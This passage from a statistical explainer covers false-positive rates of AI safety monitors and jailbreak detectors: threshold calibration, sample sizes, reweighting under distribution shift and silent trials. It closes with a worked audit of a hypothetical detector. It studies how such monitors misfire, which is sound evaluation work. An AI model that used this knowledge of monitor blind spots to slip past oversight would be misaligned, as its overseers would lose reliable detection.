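Comparing the rates of two systems takes more data than putting an upper limit on the rate of one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the sample sizes for harmful answers, and the arithmetic is the same for false alarms. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%, researchers need about 3,700 prompts per system. Running both systems on the same prompts can reduce that number, but a few hundred will rarely be enough.

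### How far a threshold can miss

The calibration scores are also a random sample, so a threshold can miss its target before anyone changes the population. If the threshold is the k-th highest of n calibration scores, the realised FPR on new prompts from the same source follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1:

FPR ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

The average of this distribution is k/(n + 1). *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits the distribution to Vladimir Vovk and sets k to (n + 1)α, rounded down. For a nominal rate of 1% and 200 prompts, k is 2, so the threshold is the second-highest score and only one score lies above it. The more natural-looking choice of leaving two scores above the threshold makes k equal to 3 and the average rate 1.5%.

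| Calibration prompts | k for a nominal 1% | Range containing 95% of realised rates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03–3.6% |
| 200 | 2 | 0.1–2.8% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5–1.7% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8–1.2% |

The *Gentle Introduction* recommends about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes. In its example, the target error rate is 10%, and with that many points the realised rate usually lies between 8% and 12%. With the same number of points and a 1% target, the realised rate can differ from the target by a much larger factor.

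In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) observed this spread with BERT, a small language model they had trained to detect phishing and spam. They drew calibration sets of different sizes from 2,000 legitimate emails and aimed for a rate of 1%. With 100 emails, the realised rate averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. With 1,000, the standard deviation was 0.2 points. They report no spread with 2,000, but only because every draw then contained all the emails.

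Tied scores cause a different problem. When Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that an email was phishing, it used only 11 different values. Any threshold must then flag or pass all emails with the same score together. The usual method of setting a threshold on validation data gave an FPR of 4.0% instead of the intended 1%. Ranking each email against the calibration scores, with ties counted towards not flagging it, brought the FPR down to 0.8%, while detection fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, which used 10 values, the FPR fell to 0.1%, but detection was only 56.4%. Averaging three randomised runs gave 105 distinct scores and raised detection to 73.2%.

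The Beta law also shows what it takes to be confident in a threshold, as opposed to right on average. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* accepts a threshold only if there is 95% confidence that the realised rate is within the target. Even with the threshold at the highest calibration score, this requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

Certifying a threshold takes at least 59 independent harmless cases for a target of 5% and 299 for 1%, so 200 prompts can never certify a 1% threshold. With 1,000 prompts, a 1% target requires setting the threshold at the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth. One of the study's four tests had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few for a target of 5% or 10%, so the monitor raised no alarms. The study rightly did not report this as a false-positive rate of zero.

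*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out that a measured rate also includes sampling error from the test set. Calibration and test error together explain the limit of about 9% that Tehabsim and colleagues used for chance variation at their 5% thresholds. With 200 calibration prompts, the realised rate has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, and testing on 500 prompts contributes another 1.0. The combined standard deviation is 1.9 points around an average rate of 5.5%.

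### Near-duplicates and repeated users

All of these limits assume independent cases. If a detector wrongly flags one message from a nurse asking about overdoses, it will probably flag the next one too, so the second message adds little information. Write m for the average number of messages per user and ρ for the correlation between false alarms on two messages from the same user. The effective sample size is roughly

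n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose 500 messages come from 50 users, ten each. If the correlation ρ between messages from the same user is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 263 independent messages, and the upper limit on the rate after a clean run rises from 0.6% to 1.1%. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to 50, and the limit is about 6%. For near-duplicates of one prompt, ρ is close to 1.

Kaur warns that putting n_eff into the usual formulas gives only a rough approximation, and prefers a statistical model of the clusters. Another common method is to resample whole users or tasks and see how much the rate varies. Neither method works when there are no alarms, because the data contain no information about ρ and every resample gives a rate of zero. In that case it is safest to calculate the limit from the number of users.

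Researchers also have to say whether they counted prompts or answers. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in total. A user receives only one answer, so the rate per answer matters too, but it cannot be calculated from those numbers. The same ambiguity arises in over-refusal tests that try each prompt several times.

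### Reweighting a borrowed set

More data from the same source narrows the interval but does not correct for a difference in population. In the AgentDojo test from *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, the calibration data supported a limit of 8.9%, but the monitor then flagged 18.7% of the harmless test cases.

The simplest correction measures the rate in each group of borrowed prompts and combines the rates with the mixture formula, using the target population's shares. If the groups have n_g independent prompts each, the standard error of the result is

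√( Σ w_g² × FPR_g × (1 − FPR_g) / n_g )

A company can count the languages, lengths and subjects of the conversations in its logs and publish the shares without publishing the conversations. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives an example of two groups whose frequencies change while everything within each group stays the same. That is a strong assumption for prompts, since it requires, for instance, that a detector flag long documents from a public dataset as often as long documents that customers paste in.

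Importance weighting does the same for individual prompts. It gives each prompt x a weight w(x), equal to the frequency of such prompts in the target population divided by their frequency in the borrowed set. The corrected FPR is the total weight of the flagged prompts divided by the total weight of all prompts.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 borrowed prompts are long documents, but a fifth of the target traffic is. Each long document gets a weight of 10, and each of the other prompts gets about 0.82. One false alarm on a long document now raises the estimate by a full percentage point. A standard formula for the effective sample size is

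n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

which gives 377 here. Even that is flattering, because everything the estimate contains about long documents comes from 20 examples. If the detector flagged none of them, its rate on long documents could still be 14%, which would add 2.8 points to the overall rate.

The estimated loss of precision from weighting depends on how it is calculated. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) discusses a case in which the weight is about 21 for a rare kind of input and 0.99 for everything else. Bounds that use the largest weight treat the calibration set as 21 times smaller, while the formula above reduces its effective size by only about a sixth. The factor of 21 is very pessimistic for the overall rate, but it is a useful reminder of how little data there is on the rare kind.

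### Weighted thresholds and their limits

The rank argument for thresholds comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that normally requires calibration and target data from the same population. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extended it to populations that differ by known weights. For a detector, the procedure would start with the new prompt's share of the total weight, then add the calibration prompts' shares in descending order of score. The threshold is the score of the first calibration prompt whose share would take the total above α.

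In the example with long documents, a new long document has a weight of 10 out of 1,010, or 0.99%. With α = 1%, that weight uses up almost the whole allowance, so the detector can flag a long document only if it scores higher than all 1,000 calibration prompts. This keeps false alarms down, but it would also make long attacks harder to flag.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of aircraft-wing noise, using intervals designed to miss the true value 10% of the time. After they changed the mix of test cases, the ordinary intervals missed it 17.8% of the time. Weighting with the known ratios reduced this to 9.2%, and weighting with estimated ratios reduced it to 9.0%. Researchers seldom know the ratios for prompts, but they can estimate them by training a classifier to separate borrowed examples from unlabelled target examples. If the classifier gives an example a probability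 p of coming from the target, its weight is p/(1 − p).

The wing data had only five features, and the shift had exactly the form that one of the classifiers assumed. Language models represent a prompt with thousands of numbers. Leong (2026) tried the same approach on four safety classifiers in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, a separate study from the one on memory poisoning. For three of them, the old and new prompts separated perfectly, and all the weights fell to the minimum that Leong had allowed. Every calibration prompt then counted equally, so the correction did nothing. The effective sample size would not have exposed the failure, because it equals the full n when all the weights are equal.

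Leong's new prompts were mostly harmful and the old ones benign, so the two sets were easy to separate. Harmless datasets would probably cause similar trouble, since Fomin's classifier could usually tell which dataset a prompt came from. Compressing the representations to 32 numbers improved coverage by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma, but Leong tested this on only one kind of shift.

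Bista and colleagues also note that, even without weights, the average realised rate cannot exceed α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance, the largest possible difference between a set of inputs' probabilities in the two populations. If a classifier can separate equal-sized samples of the two with 90% accuracy, ε is at least 80%, so with a 1% target the guarantee would still allow a rate of 81%. The actual increase can be far smaller. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on Enron emails and tested it on legitimate emails from another collection, SpamAssassin, the rate was 2.1%.

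### Kinds of input that are missing altogether

Weighting cannot correct for inputs that the borrowed set lacks, because an absent prompt has no score to weight. *KMM-CP* (2026) states the formal condition that any kind of input possible in the target population must also be possible in the calibration data.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor that combined a safety classifier with a measure of how far a conversation was from familiar ones. At a threshold that gave a false-positive rate of 1% on ordinary safe conversations, the monitor flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. If 2% of a service's traffic were in Swahili, the overall false-positive rate would be about 3%, but reweighting the ordinary conversations without adding any in Swahili would still give an estimate near 1%.

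The missing language affected another detector but not the safety classifier, which flagged none of the Swahili conversations on its own. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data that defined "familiar" cut the combined monitor's rate to 7.6%. An evaluator could have found the fault with only five Swahili conversations, because the original monitor would almost certainly have flagged at least four of them.

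### Silent trials

The most direct remedy is to run the detector on live inputs without acting on its output. Doctors call this a silent trial. *The silent trial* describes a silent trial of a model that predicted obstructed kidneys in infants. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, which is chance, on new patients. The researchers traced the drop to changes in the children's ages, in which kidney was obstructed and in the image format. After they corrected for these changes, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

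The shadow deployment by Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic was a large trial of this type. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a much smaller trial of a monitor for an AI agent. One of the monitor's rules treated repeated boilerplate as a sign of made-up content. On the first day it flagged a star-rating field that about ten legitimate sources shared, an error that would have recurred every day. The developers fixed the rule, and the monitor then raised no alarms for 26 days. By the rule of three, false alarms could still occur on up to 11% of days.

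A silent trial samples the right population only for the period it covers, and somebody still has to read the flagged cases to find out which alarms were false. Users don't see refusals during the trial, so it cannot show whether they would rephrase a refused request and trigger a second refusal. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that even in medicine, researchers use different terms for these trials and have no formal guidance on how to run them.

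Traffic may change after the trial ends, which can make the benign baseline out of date. Leong tested a monitor that compares a classifier's recent scores with a fixed reference sample and warns when they differ. On mixed production traffic, it raised 5.4 times as many false alarms unless Leong recalibrated it on representative traffic. The monitor therefore also needs a good benign baseline.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

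Researchers can run the earlier formula for a refusal judge's errors in reverse to correct the measured rate. If a is the share of real refusals that the judge recognises, b the share of answers it mistakes for refusals, and q the measured rate, the estimated true rate is

r = (q − b) / (a − b)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, one of several that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares. In the earlier example, with a = 95% and b = 2%, it corrects the measured 2.9% back to about 1%.

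The correction is uncertain because b also comes from a sample. If researchers checked 200 answers by hand and found 4 mistakes, b could be from about 0.5% to 5%. The corrected rate would then range from 2.5% to less than zero. The simulations in *Efficient Inference* used true rates from 10% to 90%, where errors of this size matter much less. For a model that refuses about 1% of ordinary prompts, it is better to have people read every reply that the judge labels a refusal.

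If nobody has checked the labels, an evaluation report can at least say so. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives false-positive rates on Dolly and four academic benchmarks, and calls them "apparent FPRs" because the datasets may contain a few unsafe examples. It adds that the true rates may be slightly lower. That inference is reasonable for those five datasets, but the rate on real users' prompts could easily be higher.

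### A worked audit

A hypothetical paper presents a jailbreak detector for public chatbots, with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Its only benign data are 200 prompts from an instruction dataset. A company considering the detector wants to know what the 1% means for its own chatbot.

According to the methods section, the researchers chose the threshold so that two of these 200 prompts scored above it. The 1% is therefore a target, and nobody has measured the rate on other prompts. Because the threshold is the third-highest score, the actual rate follows a Beta(3, 198) distribution, with a mean of 1.5% and a 95% range of 0.3% to 3.6%. A search found no near-duplicates, so the company can treat the prompts as 200 separate cases.

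Next, two employees read all 200 prompts. One of the two prompts above the threshold asks for a convincing phishing email, which is harmful under the company's policy. The other 199 are harmless. Without the phishing request, the threshold is the second-highest of 199 scores, the average becomes 1.0%, and the range becomes 0.1% to 2.8%. The published figure is a fair estimate for prompts like these, but only because the wrong label happened to cancel the mistake in the rank.

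The company's logs show that 70% of harmless messages are short, self-contained requests, 20% are follow-ups to an earlier answer, and 10% contain long documents. The instruction set has only short requests. Even if it represents the company's short requests perfectly, the overall rate could be as low as 0.1% (0.7 × 0.1%) or as high as 32% (0.7 × 2.8% + 30%). The upper figure assumes that the detector flags every follow-up and every message with a long document, which would be absurd but which nothing in the paper rules out.

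The company therefore runs the detector silently on 1,200 of its own messages, each from a different user. The two employees review every alarm and discard the correct ones.

| Kind of message | Share of harmless traffic | False alarms | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short request | 70% | 18 of 600 | 3% |
| Follow-up | 20% | 12 of 300 | 4% |
| Long document | 10% | 27 of 300 | 9% |

The overall rate is 0.7 × 3% + 0.2 × 4% + 0.1 × 9% = 3.8%. The standard error is about 0.56 points, so the 95% interval is roughly 2.7% to 4.9%. The detector would interrupt the company's users nearly four times as often as the published 1% rate implies. Half of the gap comes from short requests, the only kind in the instruction set, and half from kinds the set lacked, so reweighting the original 200 prompts could not have closed it. If the company raises the threshold to get back to 1%, it will also have to remeasure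 the detection rate, because the published 90% applies to the old threshold.

### What to report

The company could do this audit because the invented paper described its threshold and named its data. Real reports often omit even the counts. In nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. A reader can check a false-positive rate if the report includes the following:

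- The number of false alarms, the number of cases and a 95% interval, so that nobody mistakes a clean run on a small set for a rate of zero.
- The data and rule used to set the threshold, and the rate on separate data, so that a target does not pass for a measurement.
- The unit counted, with the number of distinct users or templates, so that 500 similar prompts do not count as 500 independent ones.
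- The target population and how the benign examples were chosen, so that a rate on Dolly does not become a rate for a chatbot's users.
- The rate for each kind of input, any weights used, and the kinds that are missing, so that an average does not hide a group that the detector often flags or that nobody tested.
- The policy behind the labels and the number of alarms that people read, so that correct alarms do not count as errors.
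- The detection rate at the same threshold, so that a detector does not look good merely because it seldom flags anything.
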